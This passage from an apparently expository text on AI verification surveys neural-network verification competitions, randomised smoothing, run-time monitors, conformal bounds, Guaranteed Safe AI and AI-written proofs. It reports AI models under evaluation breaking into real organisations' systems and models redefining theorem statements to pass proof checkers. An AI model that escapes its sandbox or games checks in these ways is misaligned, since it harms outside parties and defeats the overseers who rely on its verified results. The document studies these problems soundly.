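| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | As above | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | As above | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | As above | 18 | 0 | 0 |

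When researchers first verified the ACAS Xu networks, each question took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 questions within a limit of 116 seconds per question.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, yet α,β-CROWN proved every requirement on it and left more than a third of the questions about the tiny transformers unresolved. The size of the input region matters a great deal. If an input can change only slightly, most units keep the same sign throughout the region, so the tool has few cases to check. Some of the VGG16 questions allow changes to only one pixel.

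Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, though this makes it somewhat less accurate. One such network sorts the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 collection into ten categories and classifies 83.5% of test images correctly. For 66.0% of test images, the tool α,β-CROWN proved that the answer is correct and stays correct under any attack that changes each colour value by at most 2 steps out of 255. When changes of up to 8 steps are allowed, a network trained to withstand them is correct on 57.2% of images and provably robust on 35.5%. The tool had up to 1,000 seconds per image but ran out of time on 6.6% of images in the 2-step case.

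### Errors in the tools

The organisers counted 1,135 answers that were wrong or came without a valid counterexample. Agate, an unfinished tool, produced 955 of them, and its developer blames a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, produced 94. Even α,β-CROWN produced one, on a benchmark whose designers had placed counterexamples where the usual search methods rarely find them.

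These counts probably miss some false proofs. When tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce an input that demonstrates it. A false proof earns 10 points if no other tool finds a counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT may handle these networks better, but the benchmark's designers had removed nearly every image with a known counterexample, and Ladner and colleagues warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to reveal unsound tools. On other benchmarks, ten of ACT's answers were counted as errors.

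Rounding causes a subtler problem because many tools model the network with exact real numbers, while the network runs in floating-point arithmetic, where even the order of additions can change the last digits. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the rules by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a requirement while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. The 2026 rules require a counterexample to satisfy the input limits exactly and to break the requirement when the organisers run the network in one fixed software environment. A proof can still fail to hold on another processor if the output is very close to the limit.

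The organisers hope eventually to require each tool to output a proof that a separate checker can verify, as proof assistants do. The need for such proofs is growing because people now build the tools with AI. Two researchers had the coding agent Claude Code write one tool, Vibecheck, over two months, and it came second with no recorded errors.

### Transformers and language models

Language models are transformers, networks whose layers use attention to combine information from different parts of the input. Attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, and bounds on such products tend to be loose. For example, if q lies between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic only shows that q × q lies in the same range, although a square is never negative. Attention also uses exponentials and division, which a tool can't split into a few linear pieces the way it can split a ReLU.

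The vision transformers in the competition have two or three layers and three attention heads, and their designers replaced one standard component with another that is easier to verify. These models classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the proofs cover changes of at most one step out of 255 in each colour value. Another benchmark includes image generators with transformer layers. Some of these generators are larger than the vision transformers, but they have only five inputs.

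GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, about two million times as many as these vision transformers. Most companies don't disclose the size of their leading models, but Kimi K2, released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. Researchers are still looking for tighter bounds on attention, as in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) and *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026), and the NeuralSAT team has begun to work on large GPT-type models. Even if the size of the models that can be verified grew tenfold every year, it would take six or seven years to get from 76,000 parameters to the size of GPT-3.

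Besides their size, language models are hard to verify because they write an answer one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. A thousand-token answer takes a thousand runs of the network, so the bounds would have to remain tight enough to be useful even as their imprecision accumulated from run to run.

Verification becomes much easier if it covers only one prompt. The model gives every possible next token a probability, so a program can calculate the probability of a whole answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose the program has checked answers with a total probability of 97%, including rule-breaking answers with a total probability of 2%. The chance of a violation on this prompt is then between 2% and 5%, with no sampling error, because the remaining 3% is unchecked. *BEAVER* (2025) describes a deterministic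 verifier for language models. But a result for one prompt does not apply even to the same prompt with a comma added, and an agent that works for a month receives many prompts that nobody foresaw.

### Randomised smoothing

Another method never looks inside the network, so it works at any size. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved its standard guarantee in 2019. Instead of asking the classifier about an image once, the system makes many copies, adds random noise to every value in each copy, and returns the most common answer. Suppose the noise has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the classifier gives label A to a noisy copy with probability p, where p is more than one half. The most common answer is then A for every image within the distance

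R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

of the original. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normally distributed quantity stays below with probability p.

Moving the image by a distance r shifts the distribution of its noisy copies by r, and the argument depends on how much the original and shifted distributions overlap. In the worst case consistent with p, the classifier returns A on one side of a flat boundary and another label on the other, and the attacker moves the image straight towards that boundary. The probability of A then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above one half as long as r is less than R.

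The guarantee is probabilistic because p is estimated from a sample. Suppose σ is 0.25, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1, and the classifier gives label A to all of 1,000 noisy copies. By the same calculation as for a program that passes every test, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and R is 0.62. If all of 100,000 copies get label A, R rises only to 0.95. If the estimate of p is right, no change smaller than R, however it is chosen, can alter the most common answer. Among a thousand such certificates, though, about one could be wrong.

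The protection R gives depends on the size of the image. In a CIFAR-10 image, changing all 3,072 colour values by 2 steps out of 255 moves the image by 0.43, which is within 0.62. In an image with 150,528 values, the size VGG16 takes, changing every value by a single step moves it by 1.52. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed system, so the operator must run the classifier many times for each answer, and the classifier must be able to recognise noisy images.

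For text, random deletion or replacement of words can replace normally distributed noise. *CluCERT* (2025) applies smoothing to language models. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) offers a weaker but more practical certificate, which covers random disturbances of a prompt but not those chosen by an attacker. The model's performance on a certified example carries over to disturbed versions of it, except for a stated share of failures, which was 10% in one experiment. Without extra training, models could be certified only on certain tasks and to a limited extent. This guarantee depends on the distribution of disturbances, much as a measured failure rate depends on the operational profile.

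### Controllers that run for a long time

Each proof so far covers a single output. A network that steers a drone produces many outputs a second, and each one affects the next input. A proof about long-run operation has to combine the network with a model of the drone and establish an invariant of the combined system.

A barrier certificate supplies one. It is a function B that assigns a number to every state of the system. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) explains that B must be at or below some level in every starting state, above that level in every unsafe state, and never rise from one step to the next. B therefore stays at or below the level, and the system never reaches an unsafe state, however long it runs. The induction is the same as for the averaging loop.

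A Lyapunov function for a controller must fall at every step until the system reaches its target, just as n − i did in that loop. It therefore proves that the drone eventually returns to a stable hover.

Many systems face random disturbances, such as gusts of wind, and no function can fall at every step whatever the wind does. The usual solution is a supermartingale, a function that never rises on average. Suppose B is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and has an expected value after each step no higher than its present value. If the system starts in state x₀, then

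P(the system ever becomes unsafe) ≤ B(x₀).

1. Imagine stopping the system at the moment it first becomes unsafe, if it ever does.
2. B never rises on average, so its expected value under this rule is never more than B(x₀).
3. In the runs that became unsafe, B is at least 1, and in the others it is at least 0. Its expected value is therefore at least the probability of having become unsafe.

If B(x₀) is 10⁻³, the system has at least a 99.9% chance of staying safe forever. This is the strongest kind of guarantee available for a controller under random disturbances, but it is often impossible to obtain. Suppose that from every state there is at least a one-in-a-billion chance that a gust crashes the drone within the hour. The drone will then eventually crash with probability 1, just as any program with a constant failure rate above zero eventually fails, so no valid B can give a useful bound.

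Engineers can instead allow B to rise by a small amount c per step on average. The bound for T steps becomes

P(the system becomes unsafe within T steps) ≤ B(x₀) + cT.

With B(x₀) = 10⁻³, c = 10⁻⁶ and ten steps a second, the bound is 3.7% after an hour and reaches 100% after 999,000 steps, or about 28 hours. The drone may still be safe after that, but the certificate no longer guarantees it. To keep the bound below 1% for a year, c would have to be less than about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. That is smaller than the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic on a number the size of B(x₀), so a tool would have to account for rounding very carefully to verify it.

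A search for B may fail even if the system is safe. Samari and colleagues describe a looser condition that makes success more likely. It lets B rise by a limited amount for up to k − 1 steps, as long as B is no higher after any k consecutive steps than it was before them.

People often train a second neural network to serve as B. A verification tool then has to check the inequalities for every state in a region, which is the same kind of problem as bounding the output of any other network. For the drone controller in the table, for example, the tool had to prove that a Lyapunov function falls throughout 80 ring-shaped sets of states. Another VNN-COMP benchmark uses networks that combine a controller, a model of the system and a certificate. These networks have at most about 4,000 parameters, and the states have two to six dimensions. Three tools settled all 12 questions, half with a proof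 and half with a counterexample.

These proofs apply to a model of the system, which may differ from the real machine. For the drone, the model was a small neural network that approximated the physics. Samari and colleagues survey methods that work from recorded data when no good model exists. One method checks the inequalities at sample points, then uses a limit on how fast the functions can change to show that the inequalities also hold between those points. This gives a proof if that limit is correct, but the number of samples grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A grid with 100 points along each of six dimensions has a trillion points.

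### Requirements that nobody can write down

A drone's position and speed are numbers, so a formula can define which states are unsafe, but no formula defines which images show a pedestrian, which answers are helpful, or which summaries are truthful. If such a formula existed, engineers could program it instead of training a network.

Researchers mostly replace the missing definition with robustness near examples. They take an image labelled "pedestrian" by a person and prove that the network gives the same label to every image that differs only slightly from it. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) observed that most work in the field concerned requirements of this kind for images, and such requirements still make up a large part of VNN-COMP. These proofs are useful against an attacker who alters a few pixels. But they hardly ever apply to what a car's camera records, because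 its images are almost never within two steps per colour value of an image in the test set. They also can't reveal that a network confidently ignores pedestrians in wheelchairs if none of the examples shows one.

Some benchmarks use more natural changes. MetaRoom concerns a robot's camera that moves by around a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by around a four-thousandth of a degree, and α,β-CROWN settled 99 of its 100 questions. In another benchmark, a second network generates slanted versions of handwritten digits, and a proof shows that the classifier recognises all of them. The proof assumes that the second network generates the slanted digits that people would really write.

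The sentence classifier in the table shows how hard this is for language. Its two networks screen questions to chatbots, one to detect when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine and the other to detect certain medical queries. The benchmark's designers produced paraphrases of each sentence, used a language model to turn them into lists of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around the results. A proof covers every point in the box, but not paraphrases outside it that the designers didn't think of, and nobody has verified the language model that produces the numbers. In 662 of 1,080 boxes the tools found a point with the wrong label, but that point may not correspond to any sentence.

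For a car, engineers can partly avoid having to define a pedestrian by stating the requirement for the whole vehicle, such as keeping a minimum distance from every person on the road. Distance is a number, so this is a proper specification. But to prove that the car meets it, they need a model of how people on the road appear in the camera's images, and that model includes the missing definition of a pedestrian as an assumption about the world. Engineers have no quantity like distance for specifying a helpful answer.

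## Guarantees for autonomous systems with learned components

Engineers can prove that a vehicle will never hit a wall without verifying the neural network that drives it. They let the network drive only while a much simpler program could still stop the vehicle in time, a technique called run-time assurance.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes the Simplex architecture, the standard form of runtime assurance. A learned controller does the normal work while a monitor repeatedly checks the vehicle's state. If the check fails, a switch transfers control to a verified controller that has very limited capabilities but behaves predictably.

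### A braking example

Suppose a delivery vehicle is moving at speed v towards a wall at distance d. Full braking reduces its speed by b metres per second every second, so it stops within v²/(2b) metres. The monitor runs every T seconds. The worst thing the network can do between two checks is accelerate as hard as the motor allows, at rate A. The monitor therefore leaves the network in control until the next check only if

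d ≥ vT + ½AT² + (v + AT)²/(2b).

The first two terms add up to the furthest the vehicle can travel before the next check, and the last term is the distance it then needs to stop. At 10 metres per second, with a check every tenth of a second, A = 2 and b = 5, the right-hand side is 11.4 metres. If the wall is closer than that, the verified controller brakes fully.

The proof uses the invariant d ≥ v²/(2b), which means that full braking would stop the vehicle in time.

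1. The vehicle starts in a state where the invariant holds.
2. If the check succeeds, the invariant still holds at the next check, whatever the network does in between.
3. If the check fails, the vehicle brakes. Each metre of braking shortens the distance to the wall and the remaining stopping distance by one metre each, so the invariant still holds.

The vehicle therefore never hits the wall, however long it runs. The proof doesn't depend on the network, so engineers can retrain or replace the network without redoing the proof.

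Engineers can also use a shield, which alters individual commands without taking over. Here, a shield would reduce the requested acceleration to the largest value that satisfies the inequality. For machines too complicated for a simple formula, the monitor can calculate a region containing every state the machine could reach in the next few moments, provided it finishes in time.

### What the guarantee depends on

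The monitor needs an accurate value of d. If a radar can be wrong by half a metre, the monitor can subtract half a metre from every reading. But if d comes from a neural network that finds obstacles in camera images, the guarantee still depends on an unverified network. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian missing from the system's description of a scene, where all later reasoning may be logically correct and still lead to a collision.

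Some quantities, such as the grip of the road, are hard to observe at all. On ice, b might be 1 instead of 5, and the vehicle would need 53 metres. A monitor that still used b = 5 could leave the network in control until the wall was 11.4 metres away, and the vehicle would then hit it at about 9 metres per second. Brakes also wear out, so a value of b that was right for a new vehicle may be wrong three years later, even though the software hasn't changed.

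*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck et al., 2026) describes a case in which monitors helped expose such mismatches. Researchers formalised 20 requirements for a robotic arm that grabs space debris, then tested the arm in simulation and on a physical rig. The monitors detected faults the researchers had inserted. The tests also revealed hardware limitations that affected requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation.

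A safe state must also be within reach. A car can usually reach one by stopping, but a drone can't hover forever. Farrell and colleagues describe a drone for inspecting mines, where there is no GPS and the drone may lose its signal. Its fallback is to retrace its path and land without hitting the walls. In the worst case, an accident could start a fire or cause an explosion. If the return flight takes four minutes, the monitor must order it while the battery has more than four minutes of charge left.

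Finally, the fallback needs enough time. A person walking towards the delivery vehicle at 1.5 metres per second adds about 3 metres to the required distance. A person who steps out from a doorway five metres ahead makes the inequality false immediately, and no controller can then restore it. To prevent this, the vehicle would have to slow to about 6 metres per second before every such doorway. Engineers have to choose between a slower vehicle and a stronger assumption about where people can appear.

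### Why software agents often have no safe state

Stopping an agent halfway through moving customer records to a new database may leave each database with only some of the records. Stopping an agent that trades shares may leave its owner with a position that keeps losing money. Stopping an agent also doesn't recall an email it has already sent.

Engineers can sometimes create a safe state. Many databases support transactions, groups of changes that take effect either completely or not at all, so the system can cancel an unfinished transaction. A bank could hold an agent's payments for an hour before sending them. The delay helps only if something detects a bad payment within that hour.

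Detecting a misleading email is often harder than detecting an approaching wall, since no formula measures how close an email is to being misleading. A monitor can still enforce exact rules, such as spending at most £100 a day or writing only to listed addresses. These rules hold whatever the language model does, as long as every action passes through the monitor. A similar assumption failed in 2026 because test environments were misconfigured, and AI models under evaluation broke into the systems of three real organisations, as Anthropic disclosed that July.

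### Combining proofs and tests

Run-time assurance lets a verified part override an unverified one. In compositional verification, which is more general, engineers establish a property of each part separately, then prove that these properties together imply the one they want for the whole system.

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for this and applies it to a car's emergency braking. Each part has a contract, which pairs an assumption with a guarantee that must hold whenever the assumption does. The perception system must measure the distance to the car ahead within a given error. The control system must brake fully if that distance is below a threshold. The brakes must slow the car by a given amount. A proof in the proof assistant Lean shows that these guarantees together keep the car at a safe distance.

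The perception system has three sensors. The radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer does the same if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. The system uses the median of the three readings, which lies between any two of them. If the radar and laser readings are both within half a metre of the true distance, the median is too, however wrong the camera is.

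The conditions for both sensor guarantees held in 35% of the simulated scenes. The proof covered those scenes, so the researchers used all eight hours of their computing time on the other 65%. They compared the result with testing the whole car as a single unit for eight hours.

| System | Scenes covered by proof | Lower bound from testing alone | Lower bound from proof and testing |
|---|---|---|---|
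| Emergency braking | 35% | 91.55% | 94.59% |
| Drone flying along a wall | 53% | 99.61% | 99.81% |

The bounds are on the probability that a simulated run meets the requirement, and they hold with 99.8% confidence for the car and 99.9% for the drone. In both cases, the gap between the bound and 100% shrank by roughly the share of scenes the proof covered. Compositional verification therefore saves a lot of testing when the proof covers most of what the system will encounter, but the rest still needs testing.

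These bounds are far too low for long unattended operation. Even if flights were independent, the drone's bound would guarantee only a 15% chance of completing 1,000 without a violation. The case studies were also simple. The car's "camera" was the true distance plus a small random error, with no neural network, and the sensor guarantees were assumptions. Vin and colleagues consider only finite runs and leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work.

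The method reduces the work of updating the system. If engineers install a new camera, the proof for the 35% of scenes still holds because it doesn't depend on the camera, so they only have to repeat the tests on the remaining scenes.

### Conformal prediction

A monitor that relies on a neural network needs some limit on the network's errors. Conformal prediction provides one without any knowledge of how the network works. Suppose a network estimates distances from images, and engineers measure the true distance for 99 images and list the network's errors from smallest to largest. If the 95th error is 1.2 metres, the network's error on the next image will be at most 1.2 metres with a probability of at least 95%.

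1. Count the next image along with the other 99, which makes 100 errors.
2. Assume that the images are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 is equally probable.
3. The new error is then equally likely to take any place from first to hundredth, if there are no ties.
4. It is among the 95 smallest with probability 95/100, and in that case it is no larger than 1.2 metres.

The kth smallest of n errors gives a bound that holds with probability at least k/(n + 1). The highest probability this can guarantee is n/(n + 1), so a bound that fails at most once in a billion images requires about a billion measured images. The method therefore doesn't avoid the large number of tests needed to demonstrate very high reliability.

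At ten images a second, a 95% bound allows the error to exceed 1.2 metres about once every two seconds. To bound the error over a whole trip, engineers can instead record the largest error on each of 99 trips and apply the same argument to the next trip. The 95% is also an average over all conditions. If a tenth of the images show night scenes, the bound could fail on half of those and never by day, and still hold for 95% of images overall.

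The guarantee no longer holds when the surroundings change, because the new images are not exchangeable with the old ones. Suppose the engineers took their 99 images in summer, and in snow the network's error exceeds 1.2 metres on 40% of images. The bound then holds for only 60% of the snow images, but the monitor keeps subtracting 1.2 metres. A statistical test can detect such a shift, but only with enough of the new images.

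Autonomous systems can cause this shift themselves. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the example of people who drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they are used to them, and concludes that anyone deploying powerful AI should assume its inputs will change. A conformal bound therefore needs regular recalibration over years of operation, so somebody has to keep measuring true distances.

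### Assumptions that researchers leave unstated

The braking proof, the sensor contracts and the conformal bound all apply to the real world only through assumptions. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, collected such assumptions from 104 papers on cyber-physical systems, which are machines such as cars and drones that software controls. They express the role of an assumption as a rule:

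(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) and (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G).

Here m is the model, x is the data used in the design, w is the real system, e is its environment, and u stands for all four together. If the model has the property Ĝ, and the assumption A correctly links the model to reality, then the real system has the corresponding property G. On an icy road, the vehicle's model still has Ĝ, but A is false, so the rule doesn't establish whether the real vehicle has G.

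The papers, published between 2014 and 2024, contained 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. Over half of the researchers' labels for the assumptions concerned modelling, such as the form of the equations or how well they fit the machine. Only 8.5% concerned sensing or perception, although most of these machines can't act safely without sensing their surroundings. Few papers stated any assumption about their neural networks.

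Many safety guarantees also held only from certain starting states. This matters for a machine that runs unattended, because after a power cut it may restart in a state its designers never considered. An unstated assumption may still be true, so these counts don't show how many guarantees fail in practice. But when assumptions are unstated, it is hard for an operator to know what to check when conditions change. Li and colleagues ask researchers to state and test their assumptions.

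Zheng and colleagues propose a way to organise this for machines that use foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks. They leave the foundation model unverified but require it to turn what it perceives into an explicit description of objects, positions and uncertainties, which ordinary software can check. If the conditions for a reliable description no longer hold, the component should report "unknown" so that the fallback can take over.

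Their agenda lists four unsolved problems: turning informal requirements into specifications, keeping the description true to the physical world, combining different kinds of evidence into one claim, and keeping that claim valid as the system and its surroundings change. They would start with tasks where software can check the answer exactly and move on to whole vehicles later. They consider verifying a general-purpose model directly a distant goal and think safe deployment shouldn't have to wait for it.

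### The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

Dalrymple and 16 colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, want to extend this kind of guarantee to AI systems in general. Their proposal combines a world model that predicts how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification or a checkable bound on the probability that it doesn't.

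The braking example is a small case of the same idea. The formula for stopping distance is its world model, "never hit the wall" is its specification, and the invariant proof is what a verifier would produce. For a self-driving car, the proposal includes a run-time monitor that checks whether the world model's assumptions still hold, and a backup system that maintains a smaller set of safety rules when those assumptions fail.

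The proposal is much more ambitious when people are involved, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will do. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model should contain a set of possible behaviours, and that the verifier should prove safety for all of them. For example, the model could allow a pedestrian to move in any direction at up to 3 metres per second. A larger set makes the car safer but also slower.

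Specifications are also harder to write for systems with broad tasks. To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, the verifier would need a model of what happens when people follow the advice. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring only that the chatbot never gives advice it "believes" to be harmful, but nobody can reliably extract beliefs from a network.

Their treatment of error in the world model shows how long a guarantee can last. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps is really safe with probability at least

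(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Suppose each step takes a minute and ε is one in a million. The guarantee is then 59% over one year and 0.5% over ten. A 99% guarantee over ten years requires ε below about 1.9 × 10⁻⁹, which is as hard to confirm by observation as an equally low failure rate in a program. The proof removes uncertainty about what the AI does within the model, but people still have to find out how often the model is wrong.

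### Whether proof is the only way

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) makes the stronger claim that proof is the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. The paper proposes that AI systems discover useful methods and other tools turn these into ordinary code with an attached proof, so most of the powerful systems in use would not be neural networks. Chips would run only code that has a valid proof, and machines such as drones and DNA synthesisers would check each action against a specification before performing it.

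"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" argues from Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof. The paper concludes that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful hostile AI may find it.

This argument proves less than Tegmark and Omohundro claim. If a safety property has no proof, it fails in at least one "model", meaning a mathematical structure that satisfies the axioms, but that structure need not be the actual machine. They point out that computers have finitely many states, so if a completely described machine is safe, a proof exists in principle. But that proof may be impractically long, so an engineer who has failed to find one can't conclude that an attack exists.

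Tegmark and Omohundro's other main point is sound. No AI, however intelligent, can do something provably impossible. But a proof of impossibility applies to a real machine only if its axioms are true of that machine. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware that detects tampering and erases its secret keys, but they list proofs about such hardware among the problems still to solve. They also accept that some components of their plan don't yet exist.

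### Objections about the physical world

Critics object that proofs apply to symbols and that nobody has a symbolic description of the world accurate enough for these plans. They cite the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in the code, but had no proof that the landing would succeed.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also observe that the known laws of physics are extremely accurate in ordinary conditions. But nobody can calculate a tyre's grip on a wet road from the laws of particle physics. Engineers use approximations and measurements instead, so the guarantee can be no better than those.

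Safety is even harder to prove in biology. The critics argue that proving a new DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Proponents answer that they need only a narrower guarantee, such as a synthesiser that provably can't make certain known pathogens. This is much more feasible because the machine can compare each order with a list. But the guarantee wouldn't cover dangerous sequences that aren't on the list, which are people's main worry about AI-designed viruses.

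A similar exchange concerns software. An agent might send an ordinary-looking request that triggers an unknown fault in a stranger's database, and nobody can write a specification that covers every such fault. Proponents would rather verify the database, so that no request can harm it. This would protect each system that somebody rebuilds with a proof, but agents could still damage the rest.

Even a perfect model needs accurate data about the present state of the world, which can be hard to collect. A recent map of about a millionth of a human brain took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that physics alone isn't enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on the state of human cells. They propose to infer such facts from observations and leave a wide margin for what remains unknown. If the margin is too wide, though,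 the verifier can't approve anything useful.

They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, accurate world models must be possible. But a verifier needs a more accurate model to exclude every harmful plan than an attacker needs to find one that works.

Both sides agree that a proof guarantees nothing about the world if its assumptions are false. Much of their remaining disagreement is empirical. Researchers can measure how often a world model's predictions fail in a given field, and test whether a system remains useful once its model allows for everything unknown and whether AI reduces the work of modelling. Vin and colleagues had an AI write the Lean proofs for their drone in a few minutes, which supports the proponents' view that proofs will become easy to produce. The critics mainly doubt the models and data, and in that case study people still had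 to supply the wind, the sensor errors and the drone's response to commands.

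## Proofs and specifications written by AI

The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) attributes the rarity of verified software more to this kind of manual labour than to any limit of the theory. Language models can now do most of that labour for many programs. They can also write specifications, but a wrong specification is much harder to detect than a wrong proof.

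### The model proposes and the checker decides

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) uses "vericoding" to mean having a language model write code and a proof that the code meets a formal specification. The paper does this with an iterative procedure.

1. The model receives a specification with gaps where the code and the proof belong.
2. It fills the gaps.
3. A filter looks for tricks that would bypass the proof checker, and the checker examines the completed file.
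4. If both accept the file, the task is finished. Otherwise the error messages go back to the model, which may try up to five times on most tasks.

A sound checker rejects an invalid proof whoever wrote it, so nobody has to trust the model. For the same reason, Leroy could leave CompCert's register assignment unproved and check each result. A model that is right once in a hundred attempts wastes computing time but doesn't weaken the guarantee.

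However, the checker verifies only the statement in the file, which the model may have altered. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) gives the example of a theorem about the greatest element of a set. If the model redefines "greatest element" to mean any member of the set, the theorem looks the same but is much weaker. Lwin's system compares the statement with the original and searches for redefined names and extra axioms. A second session of the model then reviews the proof without seeing how the first one arrived at it.

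These checks protect a specification that somebody has already written, but they don't help if the model writes the specification too. A model that has to make the averaging program verifiable could add the precondition n ≥ 1. The proof would then succeed, but the program would still stop when the cable came loose.

### Benchmark results

Bursuc and colleagues collected 12,504 specifications written in Dafny, Lean and Verus, which verifies Rust programs. In Dafny and Verus, an automatic solver does most of the proof, and the author supplies invariants and hints. In Lean, the author usually writes the proof as a series of commands.

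The researchers tested nine models on the main tasks. Together, the models solved 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks, counting a task as solved if any model succeeded. The best single model in each language solved 68%, 31% and 18%, respectively. Most solutions needed fewer than 100 lines of code. When the researchers inspected a small sample of successes by hand, about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language.

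Two smaller Lean benchmarks also test whether models can write the specification. *VERINA* (Ye et al., 2026) has 189 programming tasks. The best model, OpenAI's o3, wrote correct code for 72.6% of them and a good specification for 52.3%, but completed only 4.9% of the proofs in one attempt each. CLEVER has 161 tasks. For each task, the model writes a specification from a description in words and proves it equivalent to a human-written reference. It then writes a program and proves that the program meets the reference. At first, no system completed all the steps on more than one task.

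Scores have since risen quickly.

| Benchmark and task | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench: complete the proofs of existing programs | 68% (2024) | 89% (2025) |
| VERINA: write the code and its proof | 25% by at least one of nine models (2025) | Up to 75% (August 2026) |
| VERINA: settle each task by proof or refutation | – | All 189 (October 2026) |
| CLEVER: the whole sequence | 1 of 161 (2025) | 59 of 161 (2026) |
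| VeriContest: write the proof | 14% in Verus (May 2026) | Every theorem, in Lean (October 2026) |

The two later VERINA results come from *P³* (2026) and *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026). *VeriContest* (2026) uses problems from programming contests. In its first results, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 97.5% of the problems, a correct specification for 57.2% and a valid proof for 13.8%, and did all three for 6.8%. Five months later, according to *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026), agents proved every theorem at a median of three minutes and about a dollar each.

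Part of this rise comes from a better setup around the model, since the later agents could consult the checker many more times. The tasks are also small. On a harder set of statements about Rust programs translated into Lean, the system in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* proved 1,054 of a sample of 2,000. Lwin found that the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, without special tools, succeeded on 93 to 100 of 100 proofs from 11 existing Lean projects. The totals fell to between 82 and 89 under a stricter rule that excludes proofs that depend on unapproved axioms, which a proof can inherit from an unproved lemma elsewhere in the project.

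CLEVER's later score looks low mainly because the benchmark contains mistakes. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) ran three agents on it and concluded that 80 of the 161 reference specifications were wrong. CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted every finding. A common mistake was to write "and" where the specification needed "if … then". For example, "the list is not empty and the result is its largest element" is false for an empty list whatever the program returns, so no program can satisfy it on every input. Two other tasks depended on open problems in mathematics. On tasks without such defects, the best agent got from the description to a proved program in 96.2% of cases, counting any defensible reading of the description as a correct specification. The agents judged for themselves which readings were defensible, although the researchers inspected the best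 agent's judgements.

Trying to prove programs correct exposed only about half of the incorrect reference specifications. In most of the other cases, the agents wrote a program and proved that it met the incorrect specification.

### Larger programs

In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified the kernel of xv6, a small Unix-like operating system that MIT uses for teaching, with the help of Claude Code. The work took 102 days, which is less than one person-year even if both worked on nothing else. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. The proof is one of the largest AI-assisted proofs of 2026, with 1.6 million lines, or about 240 for each line of the kernel, compared with 23 for seL4. The proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq) checks the proof, so nobody has to read it.

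The agents did save labour, but the comparison with seL4 isn't entirely fair, because Kaashoek and Zeldovich could start from an existing logic for concurrent programs and an existing model of the processor. They also planned the proof themselves and helped design its intermediate specifications. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

The main theorem describes what may appear on the console. If a user types `echo hello world`, the system may print only `hello world` or one of a listed set of errors. The proof has to cover eight processor cores running at once, interrupts, the disk and a power failure at any moment. It applies to the bytes of the compiled kernel, so it doesn't depend on the compiler. The theorem does not rule out information leaks between programs. It also only limits the output, so a kernel that never printed anything would satisfy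 it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that anyone can run xv6 and see that it does print.

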